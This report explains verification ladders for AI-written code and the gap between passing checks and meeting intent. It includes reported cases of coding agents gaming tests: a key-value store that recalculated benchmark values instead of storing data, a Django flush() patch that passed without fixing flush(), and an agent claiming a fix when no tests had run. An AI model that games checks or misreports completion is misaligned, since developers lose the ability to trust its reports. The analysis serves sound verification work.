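# Verification ladders for AI-generated code and the gap between syntactic, behavioural and semantic correctness

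## What does it mean for code to be correct?

A program is correct if it does what it should do. Programmers have long checked their own and one another's code for correctness, and they now also check the work of coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which are AI systems that write, run and revise code over many steps to complete a task. Developers do not always review or test code from language models, as *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2025) points out, and wrong or insecure code from these models has reached production software.

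A program can be well formed and give the right answer in every case tested, yet still not do what the person who asked for it meant. Teams therefore combine several checks in a verification ladder, an ordered set in which each check should catch errors that the earlier ones miss. Knowing which kind of correctness a check tests helps teams judge its value.

### What a coding agent does in a session

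A user starts a session by typing a request in ordinary language, such as "fix the failing tests". Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides what follows into gathering context, taking action and verifying the results, phases that blend together and repeat. For this request, the agent might run the tests to see which ones fail, read the error messages, find and read the relevant files, edit them, and run the tests again. The output of each step goes back to the language model, which uses it to choose the next step. The user can interrupt at any point. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes the same cycle for developers who build the agent into their own applications. The cycle ends when the task is complete, and ordinarily the model judges when that is and reports the work as finished.

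Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about coding agents, calls them "brute force tools for finding solutions to coding problems". Given a clear goal and a set of tools, an agent can often keep trying until something works. But it finds its mistakes largely through error messages and test results, so once the errors stop and the tests pass, there may be no sign that the goal was incomplete.

A session usually produces a patch, a proposed change to an existing code base. Programmers often submit a patch as a pull request, which is a request for the project's maintainers to merge the change.

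### Compiling, testing and specifying

A compiler translates source code, the text a programmer writes, into a form the machine can run, and stops with an error message if the text breaks the rules of the programming language. *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), from the security firm Trail of Bits, states: "Compilers don't try to prove your program correct; they just faithfully translate it." If the code follows the language's rules, a mistake in the programmer's reasoning remains in the compiled program.

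A type checker checks whether the operations in a program make sense for the kinds of value they act on (numbers, text, dates) and reports those that don't. The compiler does this in languages such as Java, but Python requires a separate tool, which many projects use and many do not.

*Validation, Verification, and Testing of Computer Software* (Adrion, Branstad and Cherniavsky, 1982) describes testing as running the software on representative samples of data and comparing the actual results with the expected ones. A unit test does this for one small piece of a program, typically a single function. A test suite is a project's collection of tests, and another program usually runs them all and lists the failures.

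A test needs an oracle, the person or thing that decides whether an observed output is right. William Howden gave an early definition in 1981, quoted on the testing site DevelopSense, with simple examples such as tables, hand-calculated values and informal descriptions of the requirements. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, surveys methods for automating this judgement; without them, a human has to check the output. Oracles can also be wrong. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* borrows two terms from decision theory for these errors. A "miss" is when a program passes although it did something wrong, and a "false alarm" is when it fails although it behaved properly. Any check on code can produce the same two errors. The rest of this report calls them false acceptance and false rejection, and measures both against the requester's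 intent.

Intent is what the requester wants, whether or not anybody wrote it down. A specification is a written statement of required behaviour, in prose, tests or logic. Boehm (1979), in *Software Engineering*, sorted specifications by how strictly they are written. Informal ones use free natural language and need almost no training, but they are prone to ambiguity and omissions. Formatted ones follow a standard syntax, so software can check them for gaps, though a writer can still use a term like "mode" without defining it. Formal ones are written in mathematics. They take far more expertise and time, but they remove nearly all the ambiguity and allow a proof that the program matches them. Boehm also collected specifications that nobody could test, including one from a 1961 paper: "The program shall satisfactorily process all input traffic presented to it." A request to a coding agent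 is an informal specification, and usually a short one.

### Four programs for one request

Suppose a shop owner asks an agent for "10% off orders over $100". The agent has to write a Python function that takes the total of an order and returns the amount to charge. Here is one attempt:

```python
def amount_due(total: float) -> float:
    if total > 100
        return total * 0.9
    return total
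```

The second line lacks a colon at its end. Python compiles a file before running it, so it stops here with a syntax error and none of the function ever runs. Now suppose that the agent restores the colon but puts the number in quotation marks:

```python
    if total > "100":
```

This line obeys the grammar of the language, but the quotation marks turn 100 into text, so the line compares a number with text. A type checker reports the problem before anyone runs the program. Without one, the program starts normally and crashes when it reaches this line. Syntactic correctness means that code parses, passes the type checker and builds, so both of these attempts lack it.

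The next attempt is free of such errors:

```python
    if total >= 100:
```

The agent runs two unit tests, which check that an order of $50 costs $50 and an order of $150 costs $135. Both pass, so the function is behaviourally correct, meaning that it gives the expected result in the cases that were run. But it is still wrong, because it uses `>=` ("greater than or equal to") and so charges $90 for an order of exactly $100, when the discount is only for orders over $100. A test at that amount would fail. Behavioural correctness is always relative to a set of cases, so a program can lose it when somebody adds a test, even if the code stays the same.

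With `>` in place of `>=`, the function follows the written rule at every possible total, but the program still charges some customers the wrong amount. The shop sends its invoices at the end of the month, after customers have returned what they do not want, and the owner wanted to reward people for what they keep. The agent, however, placed the discount before the step that deducts returns. If a customer orders $120 worth of goods and returns an item priced at $30, the program takes 10% off the $120, which gives $108, then credits the returned item at its discounted price of $27, so the customer pays $81. The customer should pay $90, because the goods they kept were worth $90, which is not over $100.

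This last program lacks semantic correctness, which means that the code does what the requester meant in every case and condition that matters to them. The invoice is $9 short even if the owner is to blame for not mentioning returns. An agent that searched the shop's code might have found the step that deducts returns and asked about it.

Trail of Bits describes a case involving Vendetect, a tool for detecting copied source code that one of its engineers maintains. When Vendetect crashed for a user, the user asked Claude for help. Claude concluded that a recursive function (one that calls itself) was the cause, and submitted an extensive pull request that rewrote it. The rewrite stopped the crash, but Vendetect no longer produced any output and its unit tests failed. The engineer went back to the original code and found that the function was correct. The user's repository contained two files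 whose names differed only in capitalisation, which a Mac's file system treats as the same name by default. Git, the version control program, had reported an error, and Vendetect had passed it on. The test suite exposed the bad patch, but a person who checked only whether the crash was gone would have accepted it.

### Two meanings of "semantic"

Writers on AI-generated code broadly agree on what a syntax error is, but they use "semantic" in two senses and do not always make clear which they mean.

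One usage comes from formal verification, which proves properties of programs mathematically. In this sense, a program is semantically correct if it meets its specification on every input the specification allows. *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025), a review of methods for generating programs, uses roughly this sense of correctness when it describes a "near-miss syndrome", in which language models write valid, plausible-looking code with subtle semantic bugs that make it fail on specific inputs. The `>=` in the discount function is a bug of this kind. *TrustedCode* (2026), which evaluates language models on writing code that software can verify, distinguishes semantic errors from syntax and typing errors, and recognises that they can occur in the specification as well as in the program.

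In the other usage, code is semantically correct if it does what people want. Khachaturov (2026), in the Cambridge lecture course *Reliable Software and Security Engineering with Unreliable Tools*, contrasts validity ("Does it compile?") with intent ("Does it do what I want?") and concludes that syntactically valid code need not be semantically correct. The discount function with `>` is semantically correct by the formal standard, with the written rule as the specification, but not by Khachaturov's, because it does not do what the shop wanted.

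From here on, semantic correctness always has this second, wider meaning. This makes it harder to check, because software can compare a program with a formal specification but has no direct access to what a person meant. A proof does not remove this difficulty. Collofello (1988), in *Introduction to Software Verification and Validation*, a teaching module from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, reports Howden's view that a proof only shows one description of a product to be equivalent to another. Somebody still has to establish that the formal specification reflects what the user expects.

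Even a request that looks complete can leave the intent open. Trail of Bits asked three leading models of late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, to translate a tiny function from C into Python. The function adds 1 to an integer, and all three models produced the same obvious translation. But C integers have a maximum size, and adding 1 to the largest has no defined result. The program might wrap round to another number or crash. In Python, the number keeps growing. Whether that difference matters depends on what the original programmer expected to happen at the limit, which the C code doesn't record.

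Other papers use "semantic error" more loosely. Chacón Sartori (2025), in *Architectures of Error*, gives the example of `"1" + 4`, which adds text to a number. *TrustedCode* would put this under a separate heading for typing. *SemGuard* (2025), which tries to correct code while a model is still writing it, addresses semantic errors that neither compilation nor unit tests reveal. This describes the errors by the checks that miss them, so a better test suite would shrink the category.

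Much research uses the term "correctness" without a qualifier. *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* defines it as adherence to a given problem specification and verifies it by running tests. This is the standard measure in benchmarks, which need a score that a machine can compute, but strictly speaking it measures behavioural correctness. *CodeTD* (2026), a study of how to detect wrong code before running it, also relies on tests but acknowledges that they may be incomplete, expensive, unsafe to run or missing.

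The distinction matters more now because, according to *CodeTD*, modern code models rarely make syntax errors. About 78% of incorrect programs contain logical errors, meaning that the program runs but does not turn the input into the output that the prompt asked for. *Position Paper* (2025) arranges errors in a similar order, from syntax errors, which compilers catch, through crashes at run time to faults in what the program computes, which take much deeper analysis to find. Khachaturov argues that when people wrote all code, a program that compiled was some evidence that a human had reasoned about the logic, but that this is no longer true now that models can easily produce valid syntax. One of his examples is a two-line function that looks up a user in a database by inserting the user's identifier directly into a command. The function is valid Python and works for every ordinary identifier,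 but an attacker can change somebody's password by supplying a specially written one.

### Verification and validation

Software engineers described this divide as verification versus validation long before language models wrote code. Barry Boehm wrote about it in *Guidelines for verifying and validating software requirements and design specifications* (1979) and again in a journal article, *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications* (1984). The textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* quotes the 1984 article as distinguishing validation, "am I building the right product?", from verification, "am I building the product right?" Verification compares the program with its specification, while validation compares it with the need that the specification was supposed to capture. The discount function with `>` would pass verification but fail validation.

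Boehm argued in *Software Engineering* that if engineers only turn an arbitrary specification into a program that satisfies it, "we are not discharging our full responsibility as software engineers". He had seen one team build an order-processing system with exemplary programming technique but too little effort put into defining what the system as a whole was for. The result was less efficient, more error-prone and more frustrating to use than the clumsy manual procedure it replaced. People's needs can also change while a program is being written. At one IBM software organisation, a quarter of the average project's requirements changed during development, so a program could satisfy its original specification but no longer do what people wanted.

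The meanings of "verification" and "validation" have never fully settled. The standards collected in *Verification (glossary)* and *Validation (glossary)* in SEBoK, a reference work for systems engineers, stay close to Boehm in relating verification to the specified requirements and validation to the intended use. Collofello warns that the terminology is "often confusing and conflicting", then defines validation as evaluating software at the end of its development to ensure that it is free from failures and complies with its requirements. Much of that would count as verification under Boehm's distinction. In the National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a US committee that reviewed the Space Shuttle's software traced the words to the Latin for "truth" and "to be worth", then observed that practitioners no longer tried to keep the activities apart.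 The term "verification ladder" uses "verification" just as loosely, since a ladder can include peer review and trial in real use, both of which can show that a program is the wrong product even when it matches its specification exactly.

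## Why do passing tests not show that the agent built the intended thing?

The discount function with `>=` passed both of its tests, but it was wrong for an order of exactly $100. Tests cover only some of a program's inputs, so they can miss the ones that make it fail. A program can also pass because the tests were based on an incomplete request, because they ran in conditions unlike real use, or because it produced the expected result for the wrong reason. More tests of the same kind help find missed inputs but do little about the other problems.

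### Testing a sample of the inputs

Edsger Dijkstra argued in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show ...". His example was a machine at his university with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. Each multiplication took tens of microseconds, but there were 2^54 possible pairs, about 18 quadrillion, and trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The machine would perform a negligible fraction of these multiplications in its lifetime, but nobody knew in advance which ones, so all of them had to be right.

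*Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay on Dijkstra's remark, points out that testing can prove a function correct if it has a finite set of inputs and every one is tested. A circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers has only 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, which a computer can try in seconds. Most programs have far too many inputs for this, so testers can try only a sample.

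Suppose a program fails on a fraction e of its inputs, and a tester draws k inputs independently at random. Each test passes with probability 1 − e, so all k pass with probability (1 − e)^k. In *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues calculate this for a program that fails on one input in 10,000. The chance that it passes 1,000 tests is 0.9999^1000, or about 90%.

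If a program fails on a fraction e of inputs, a tester running k independent random tests has a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure when (1 − e)^k is at most 0.05. So k must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − e), which is close to 3/e when e is small. That is about 30,000 tests for a failure rate of one in 10,000 inputs, and about three million for one in a million.

The 90% is the chance that a faulty program passes. The chance that a passing program is faulty also depends on how common faulty programs were to begin with. If half of an agent's programs have this fault and the rest have none, a program that passes 1,000 random tests still has a 47.5% chance of being faulty, down from 50%. If it passes 30,000, the chance falls to about 5%.

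The larger a program is, the more confidence we need in each part. Dijkstra reasoned that if a program has N components and each is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with probability roughly p^N. If each of a thousand components is 99.9% likely to be correct, the whole program is only about 37% likely to be correct.

### What the random-input formula leaves out

The fraction e depends on how the tester draws the inputs. *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013) distinguishes between drawing uniformly from all inputs the program accepts and drawing according to an operational profile, which describes how often each input occurs in real use. The two methods can give very different estimates of how much a fault matters.

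In 1994, users learned that Intel's Pentium processor gave wrong answers to certain divisions. According to *The Pentium Problem*, Intel said the error affected about one in nine billion random divisions and estimated that an average spreadsheet user could encounter it once in 27,000 years. IBM countered that common spreadsheet programs, recalculating for 15 minutes a day, could produce errors as often as once every 24 days, about 400,000 times as often as Intel's estimate. Both companies had a commercial interest in their answer, since IBM made a competing processor. But critics of Intel's method soundly objected that some of the bad inputs, which the chip got wrong every time, might be unusually common in ordinary calculations.

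The formula also treats a test as only an input. Amrollahi and colleagues give the example of a race condition, a fault that appears only when two parts of a program act at the same time in an unlucky order. Tests that run one step after another never trigger it, however many inputs they try. They also describe a database log that adds a record and then updates its index in a separate step. If the power fails between the two steps, the index is wrong, but ordinary tests miss this fault because they do not simulate a power failure.

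Finally, the formula assumes that the oracle recognises every wrong output. Such an oracle is difficult to provide (the oracle problem). Working out 30,000 discounted prices by hand is impractical, and the author of a second program to calculate them might misread "over $100" in the same way as the first. If the oracle catches only a fraction d of the wrong outputs, the chance that a faulty program passes rises to (1 − de)^k. An oracle that catches half of them doubles the number of tests needed, and if d is zero, no number of tests will reveal the fault.

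### Choosing tests instead of drawing them

Good testers, however, do not pick inputs at random. Suppose the discount function with `>=` accepts totals from $0 to $200 in whole cents. Only one of the 20,001 possible totals gives a wrong price, so a tester who picks totals at random needs about 60,000 tests for a 95% chance of finding it. A tester who knows that programmers often make mistakes at boundaries tries $100 and finds it at once.

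The advantage depends on how well the tester chooses. One common method, partition testing, divides the inputs into groups and tests at least one from each. *STADS* (2018), a paper on the statistics of software testing, reports that experiments by Duran and Ntafos found this only slightly better than random testing. Weyuker and Jeng later found that its effectiveness varies with the failure rate in each group. In the discount function, for example, a single test from a group of all totals from $100 to $200 has about a one in 10,000 chance of finding the fault, while a test from a group containing only $100 is certain to find it. But the tester has to suspect that total before giving it its own group.

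Amrollahi and colleagues accept that chosen tests raise the chance of catching known kinds of bug, but argue that such tests cannot rule out failures that nobody anticipated. Java's standard binary search, which looks for an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving it, had a bug for nearly a decade. It found the midpoint by adding two positions and dividing by two, and in a very large list the sum exceeded the maximum value of Java's ordinary integer type. A test with a large enough list would have exposed the bug, but nobody had included one, and a million random tests on short lists would all have passed.

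They also cite a limit from the theory of computation. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, and Rice's theorem extends this to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. A tester faces this problem when a program is still running after an hour and could be either stuck or about to finish. These theorems rule out a method that works for all programs, but somebody may still be able to prove that a particular program stops. The theorems also apply to software that searches for proofs, and Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that such a search may fail for some correct programs. For code as simple as the discount function, the number of inputs is a much bigger obstacle than undecidability.

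### Three gaps between a passing check and the intended program

Even a test of every input would not have caught the shop's problem with returned goods, because the function with `>` does follow the written rule. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, a paper from UC Berkeley, offer a framework that separates this kind of failure from a missed input. It has six elements:

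| Symbol | Meaning | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| I | Intent: what the people responsible want | Reward customers for what they keep |
| R | Requirements: the written record of that intent | "10% off orders over $100" |
| W | World: the real conditions of use | The live shop and everything connected to it |
| M | Environment model: the conditions assumed in checking | The function receives totals in dollars |
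| P | Program | `amount_due` |
| E | Evaluator: whatever accepts or rejects the program | The two unit tests |

A developer or agent revises P until E(P, R, M) = pass, but the shop owner needs P to satisfy I in W. Three gaps can separate these two conditions.

An evaluation gap exists when E accepts a program that violates R under the conditions in M. The function with `>=` is an example.

The requirement gap is the difference between R and I. In the shop example, the requirements didn't mention returns. Requirements can also be ambiguous, conflict with one another or go out of date. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of "Prioritize VIP traffic", which could mean one thing to a company's networking team and another to its billing team.

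The model gap is the difference between M and W. Suppose the tests supply order totals in dollars but the live shop supplies them in cents. A $50 order then arrives as 5,000 and gets a discount, although the function is right for the inputs its author expected. *One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of a medical device that patients will use themselves, which trained nurses alone cannot adequately test.

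A proof that P satisfies R can close the evaluation gap because it covers every case that M allows, provided that R and M are fixed and the proof system is sound. An attempt to prove the function with `>=` correct would fail at $100. The function with `>` would pass, because a proof assumes R and M and cannot show that either is right.

### The database that did not store its data

Krentsel and colleagues take their main example from early runs of Jitskit, a pipeline that an overlapping team built for an earlier paper, *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026). In Jitskit, AI agents repeatedly design, write and test a key-value store, a simple database that keeps each value under a key and returns it on request. The paper's main experiments used Claude Code with Anthropic's Opus 4.7 model.

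After about 12 rounds without progress, the store became about six times faster. It passed its correctness tests, but the size of the gain surprised a human reviewer, who read the code and found a random number generator in the part that was supposed to look up values. The benchmark used a formula to generate each test value from the key and a small seed (a starting number). The agent had worked out the formula, so its store kept only a 16-byte seed for each key and recalculated the value whenever a test read it.

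The store was fast because it saved space. The paper's example specification has 250 million keys with 100-byte values, 25 GB in total, and a memory budget of 8 GB. A real store of that size has to keep most of its values on disk, which is slow, but the seeds would take up only 4 GB and fit in memory. The tests checked that the store returned the bytes they had written, and it always did. With a customer's actual data, it would have returned the wrong values.

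Krentsel and colleagues find both outer gaps here. The requirements didn't say that the store must keep whatever values its clients supply, and the benchmark used predictable values when real ones can be anything. If the team adds the storage requirement but keeps the benchmark, a store that recalculates the values instead of keeping them still passes the tests. If the team switches to unpredictable values instead, recalculation fails, but the requirements still omit storage. If the requirements also fail to mention crashes, a store that keeps everything in memory could return every random value correctly, then lose them all when the machine restarts.

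The model gap is clear, but the requirement gap is more debatable. In the example specification that Liu and colleagues print, reading a key must return the "last Upsert", meaning the value most recently written to that key. If the agent had that line, its store violated the requirements for any value outside the benchmark's pattern, and the only thing missing was a test with such a value. Users also probably do not care whether a database stores the bytes themselves if it can reliably reproduce them. Liu and colleagues take a similar view of another shortcut, in which the agent used each key directly as a position in an array. This worked only because the keys in the test data were closely packed integers. If the real keys will be too, Liu and colleagues suggest recording that in the specification and allowing the design.

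A simpler requirement gap arose when the team specified an "8 GB memory budget". The agent built an index that used all 8 GB, and the system ran out of memory within 30 seconds of the evaluation starting. The person who wrote the specification had assumed that any reasonable design would leave some memory for other work. After the team added a field for spare memory, the same agent left about 15% free.

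### Can anyone certify that the outer gaps are closed?

Krentsel and colleagues argue that, in an open and changing world, nobody can generally certify that the requirement gap or the model gap is closed.

On the requirement gap, the authors start from the fact that people often recognise a wrong result more easily than they can state the rule it breaks. Few people would think to write that a database must store data, and the authors admit that they didn't. People also discover what they want by using a program. A manager may realise that large refunds need human approval only after an agent has paid one out. The people responsible can't judge every possible outcome in advance, because somebody would first have to describe every condition that could matter. Software that predicts their judgements might agree with all their past decisions and still get a new case wrong.

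The argument is that reasoning within the model M cannot settle the model gap, because the gap concerns what M leaves out. The same problem applies to whatever a more detailed model still omits. Testing in the real world avoids this, but some conditions, such as large outages, are too expensive or dangerous to try, and others do not exist yet.

Part of the argument is true by definition. Krentsel and colleagues define intent as having no authoritative written form and count any statement of it as part of R, so no document could ever certify that R matches intent. The observations about how people discover what they want are more informative because they give reasons to expect actual mismatches.

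The authors allow an exception for bounded problems, such as an 8-bit adder that only has to return the right sum for every pair of inputs. The requirements can state this exactly, and the model can include every pair, so both gaps close for that one property. Speed, power consumption and heat tolerance would each need further requirements. But the example depends on the assumption that nobody wants anything else from the adder, which no test of the circuit can confirm. In practice, an authority can settle what is required by declaring a document final, much as a published instruction set defines what each processor instruction must do.

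The argument also does not show how large the gaps are. Nobody can certify that a ten-line script for renaming holiday photos does everything its owner wants, but the owner can look at the renamed files and be satisfied. Krentsel and colleagues propose to keep narrowing the gaps, partly by learning from deployment, and to spend more effort where a failure would do more harm. That advice would be sensible even if the gaps in some programs could be closed.

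### A test that passed for the wrong reason

The tests of the key-value store needed more realistic data, but a test with suitable data can still accept a wrong program if something other than the requested behaviour satisfies its check. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) examines an example from Django, a widely used Python framework for building websites.

Programs often collect their output in a buffer and send it in batches. Calling `flush()` sends whatever is waiting. Django wraps the output of its commands, and Thomas Riccardi reported in *flush() on self.stdout/stderr management commands doesn't work* that calling `flush()` on this wrapper had no effect. During a long migration (a change to the structure of a database), the screen showed "Running migrations:" and nothing more until the work finished. Riccardi expected to see the name of each migration while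 it was running.

Django's official test for the repair replaces the real output with a mock, a stand-in that records the calls it receives. The test writes "Working...", calls `flush()` on the wrapper, writes "OK", and checks that the mock recorded a flush.

Gao gave the problem to two fairly small models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and Devstral Small 2 24B. Devstral made the wrapper's `flush()` pass the call on to the real output, as the official repair does. Qwen left `flush()` unchanged and added a flush to the wrapper's `write()`. The official test passed, and the agent reported the problem as fixed. But when Gao traced the calls, both flushes recorded by the mock came from the two writes, and none came from the test's call to `flush()`.

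Gao then cleared the mock's record after a write and called only `flush()`. With Qwen's patch, the record stayed empty. Another check used an output that supports writing but has no `flush()` method. This worked before Qwen's patch but crashed with it.

| Version | Official test | `flush()` after clearing the record | Output with no `flush()` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Official repair | Pass | Pass | Pass |
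| Qwen's patch | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Devstral's patch | Pass | Pass | Pass |

This is an evaluation gap, and a better test closes it. The official test's oracle accepts a flush from any source, so the test would pass however many times it was repeated.

The official test could pass for the wrong reason even with the correct repair. When Gao removed the line that calls `flush()`, the test still passed, because Python flushed the output when it discarded the wrapper at the end. Removing the call made the test fail only after Gao had the test write directly to the mock and kept Python from discarding the wrapper.

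It is less clear than the table suggests whether Qwen's patch met Riccardi's intent. The patch flushes after every write, so it would probably have resolved the practical complaint by showing the name of each migration on time. But the report's title was about `flush()` itself, which still did nothing, so other developers who called it would have found it just as broken. The crash is a fault under either reading of Riccardi's intent.

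A wrong program can also pass by coincidence. In another of Gao's Django cases, Qwen repaired one kind of sorting but broke another. Records that should have been sorted by rating, highest first, were sorted by key instead. If key 1 has a rating of 1 and key 2 has a rating of 9, the wrong record comes first. If the ratings are swapped, key 1 belongs first anyway, so the output is correct despite the fault. The patch passed all six final checks, although some of Django's other existing tests would have caught the mistake.

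### Correct facts and wrong conclusions

An agent also has to interpret its test results before it reports that the work is finished. Gao tested this step separately by giving models records of checks and asking what had happened and what verdict followed. In one condition, Qwen3 reported the facts correctly in 40 of 50 responses but reached the right verdict in only 32 of those. In the other eight, it erred on the side of caution by declining to give a verdict even though it had the facts it needed.

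A second experiment found the opposite combination. Two models produced 128 outputs about 16 checks, and all 122 verdicts they delivered were correct. But 16 of those outputs misstated the facts, and another 11 had the facts right but claimed more than the record supported. A developer who looked only at the verdicts would have missed these errors.

In the repair experiments, one Devstral run claimed a fix although neither requested test suite had run any tests. The agent's edit had broken a function that Django's test runner needs at start-up, so both suites stopped with an error. When Gao restored the original function during start-up only, the tests ran on the agent's version and failed.

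These results do not show how often coding agents make such mistakes, because Gao chose the 31 repair tasks to suit the question and the two repair models are much weaker than the leading ones of late 2026. A stronger model might write the correct `flush()` patch every time, but the official test would still accept the wrong one.

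## How is a verification ladder arranged?

Qwen's `flush()` patch passed Django's official test, but a programmer who read the patch could have noticed that it left `flush()` unchanged. A verification ladder relies on different checks catching different errors. How well it works depends on how many errors each layer catches and whether the layers miss the same ones. The order of the layers mainly affects efficiency.

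### Published ladders

In *The Verification Ladder*, Phoenix (2025) arranges six levels of verification for developers who use coding agents. Static types are at the bottom. Above them are runtime validation, which checks the shape of data as it enters the program, then unit tests, then integration tests, which check several components together. Property-based tests come next. The programmer states a rule, for example that sorting a list must not change its length, and a tool tests it on thousands of generated inputs. Formal verification is at the top.

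Vary's *The verification ladder for AI coding tools* has four stages, each a command in the Vary programming language's tools. `vary check` looks for structural problems, and `vary test` runs the tests. `vary mutate` checks the tests themselves by putting small faults into the program and seeing whether any test fails. `vary validate` applies the project's final requirements. The advice is to run the least resource-intensive command that can give useful information, and to move on only when that stage finds no problems.

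Such ladders are older than coding agents. SPARK, a restricted version of the programming language Ada for critical software, comes with a tool that proves properties of programs. AdaCore and Thales' *Implementation Guidance for the Adoption of SPARK* (2020) describes five levels of use, from Stone to Platinum. Microsoft's *Only believe what you can validate* (2026) has a longer ladder for code that agents write to replace old business systems, so some of its layers compare the new program with the old one.

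| Ladder | Layers, from the bottom up | What the order follows |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | Static types; runtime validation; unit tests; integration tests; property-based tests; formal verification | Confidence, with cost rising alongside |
| Vary | Structural check; tests; deliberate faults; final requirements | Cheapest informative check first |
| SPARK, in AdaCore and Thales | Stone: valid SPARK code; Bronze: correct initialisation and data flow; Silver: no run-time errors; Gold: key properties; Platinum: full functional proof | What the tool has proved |
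| Microsoft | Build; style check; security scan; unit tests; integration tests; same results as the old system on realistic data; speed and resource use; end-to-end tests; parallel run on live traffic | From the bare minimum to real use |

Phoenix's chart gives 60% confidence for the first three levels together, 80% once integration tests are added, 95% with property-based tests and 100% with formal verification. The text under the chart instead gives 80% for the first three levels. He cites no source for these figures and doesn't explain what they are percentages of, so they can't be used to calculate how many errors will go undetected.

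Phoenix's sample unit tests are for a discount much like the shop's. One is labelled "applies 10% discount for orders over $100", but another expects a $10 discount on an order of exactly $100. Together they would reject the correct rule, with `>`, and accept the faulty one, with `>=`. Perhaps he meant "$100 or more", and the label is wrong. Either way, an agent that works until these tests pass will give the discount at $100. The higher levels will not help if their author copies the rule from the tests.

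SPARK's levels are more tightly connected, because each one includes the guarantees of those below it. AdaCore and Thales note that programmers run the proof tool with the same settings for Silver and Gold. At Silver, the tool proves that the program can't fail with errors such as division by zero. To reach Gold, programmers write down further properties that matter for safety or security, and the tool proves those as well.

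The parts of a program need not all reach the same level. AdaCore and Thales recommend Bronze for as much code as possible, Silver as the default for critical software, and Gold only for the parts with key properties to protect. *Climbing the Software Assurance Ladder*, by Dross, Foliard and colleagues, gives the example of SHOLIS, whose developers took its most critical parts to Platinum and less critical functions only to Silver.

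### Four meanings of "higher"

A higher layer may require more resources, give a stronger guarantee, catch a different kind of error, or depend less on whoever wrote the code. These four criteria often put the layers in different orders.

The order of checks on a verification ladder can depend on whether they are ranked by running time or by how many inputs their results cover. A Java compiler checks the types in a whole program in seconds, and the result holds for every input. A test suite can take many minutes, so it ranks higher by running time, but it covers fewer inputs.

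However, a check can cover every input and still be weak. Suppose somebody proves that `amount_due` never charges more than the order's total. The proof covers every order, but the property also holds for the faulty version with `>=` and for a function that always charges nothing. A single unit test at exactly $100 rejects both.

One reasonable definition is that check A is at least as strong as check B if every program that passes A would also pass B. SPARK's levels fit this definition. Under it, neither the proof nor the unit test is at least as strong as the other. For example, a function that adds a $5 fee to orders under $50 passes the test at $100 but breaks the rule against overcharging. Phoenix's example of formal verification is weaker still. It checks whether two numbers up to a chosen limit can sum to more than the largest 32-bit integer, and it doesn't examine any program.

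Some properties can be fairly easy to prove but hard to test. Dross and colleagues give the example of a lift that must not move while its doors are open. They also describe how the engineering company Altran combines proof and testing. Programmers write postconditions, which are logical statements that must hold of a program's result whenever it finishes. Altran proves that the code has no run-time errors, then uses the postconditions as the oracle for randomly generated tests. The specification is as demanding as one for a full proof, but the tests check it on only a sample of inputs.

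Other layers differ in the kind of error they catch. Microsoft puts speed and resource use three levels above unit tests, but a load test is not a stricter unit test. It can show that a program is too slow without checking the prices. *The Harness Inventory*, a catalogue of checks for agentic coding from mid-2026, therefore sorts checks along several axes instead of on one ladder, including what a check examines, what it costs, when it runs and whether an agent can read its output and correct the code.

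Another axis is who defines right and wrong. The rules of a compiler or a scanner for known vulnerabilities come from outside the project, while the project has to write its own tests. Ranking checks by their independence from the project nearly reverses the usual order. An agent can't change the grammar of Python to suit its code, so the compiler is one of the most independent checks available. But if the agent misreads "over $100" in the discount request, it can put the same mistake into the function, the unit tests, the property-based tests and the formal specification, and the function will pass all these checks. The compiler can't catch the mistake either, because it has no rule about discounts. Catching it takes a check based on a separate reading of the request, ideally by the shop owner. Even that may not be enough if the owner has forgotten about returns. *The Harness Inventory*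 lists wrong and missing requirements among the errors that none of its layers catch.

### What share of errors escapes?

Let d₁ be the share of errors that the first layer catches, d₂ the share that the second catches of those that reach it, and so on. Each layer lets through 1 − dᵢ of what it receives, so the share that escapes all n layers is:

(1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂) × … × (1 − dₙ)

Suppose an agent writes 1,000 wrong programs. A type checker catches 30% of them, which leaves 700. Tests catch 60% of those, which leaves 280, and a reviewer catches half of the rest, which leaves 140. The share that escapes all three layers is 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.14. Layers can also reject correct programs. If each of the three rejects 5% of the correct programs it receives, together they reject about 14% of them.

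The formula is exact if each layer's rate describes the errors that reach it. It is an estimate if the rates come from measuring each layer separately. A reviewer who finds half the errors in a mixed batch may find a much smaller share once the type checker and tests have removed the obvious ones. Multiplying separately measured rates is valid only if the misses are independent, meaning that an error that gets past one layer is no more likely than any other to get past the next.

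If two checks each miss 20% of errors, independence predicts that 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% get past both. If they miss exactly the same errors, 20% get past both, and the second check adds nothing. For cases in between, let m be the share that each check misses and φ the correlation between their misses, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that they always miss the same errors. The share that both miss is:

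m² + φ × m × (1 − m)

A correlation of 0.4 gives 10.4%, more than two and a half times the estimate under independence. The second check then catches only 48% of the errors that reach it, although it catches 80% when tested alone.

Two checks' misses can be correlated even if the checks have nothing in common except the errors they examine. Suppose that half of the errors are easy and neither check misses them, while the other half are hard and each check misses 40% of them. Each check then misses 20% of all errors. If their misses are independent among the hard errors, both checks miss 40% × 40% = 16% of those, or 8% of all errors. This is twice the simple estimate of 20% × 20% = 4%.

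### Separately written programs

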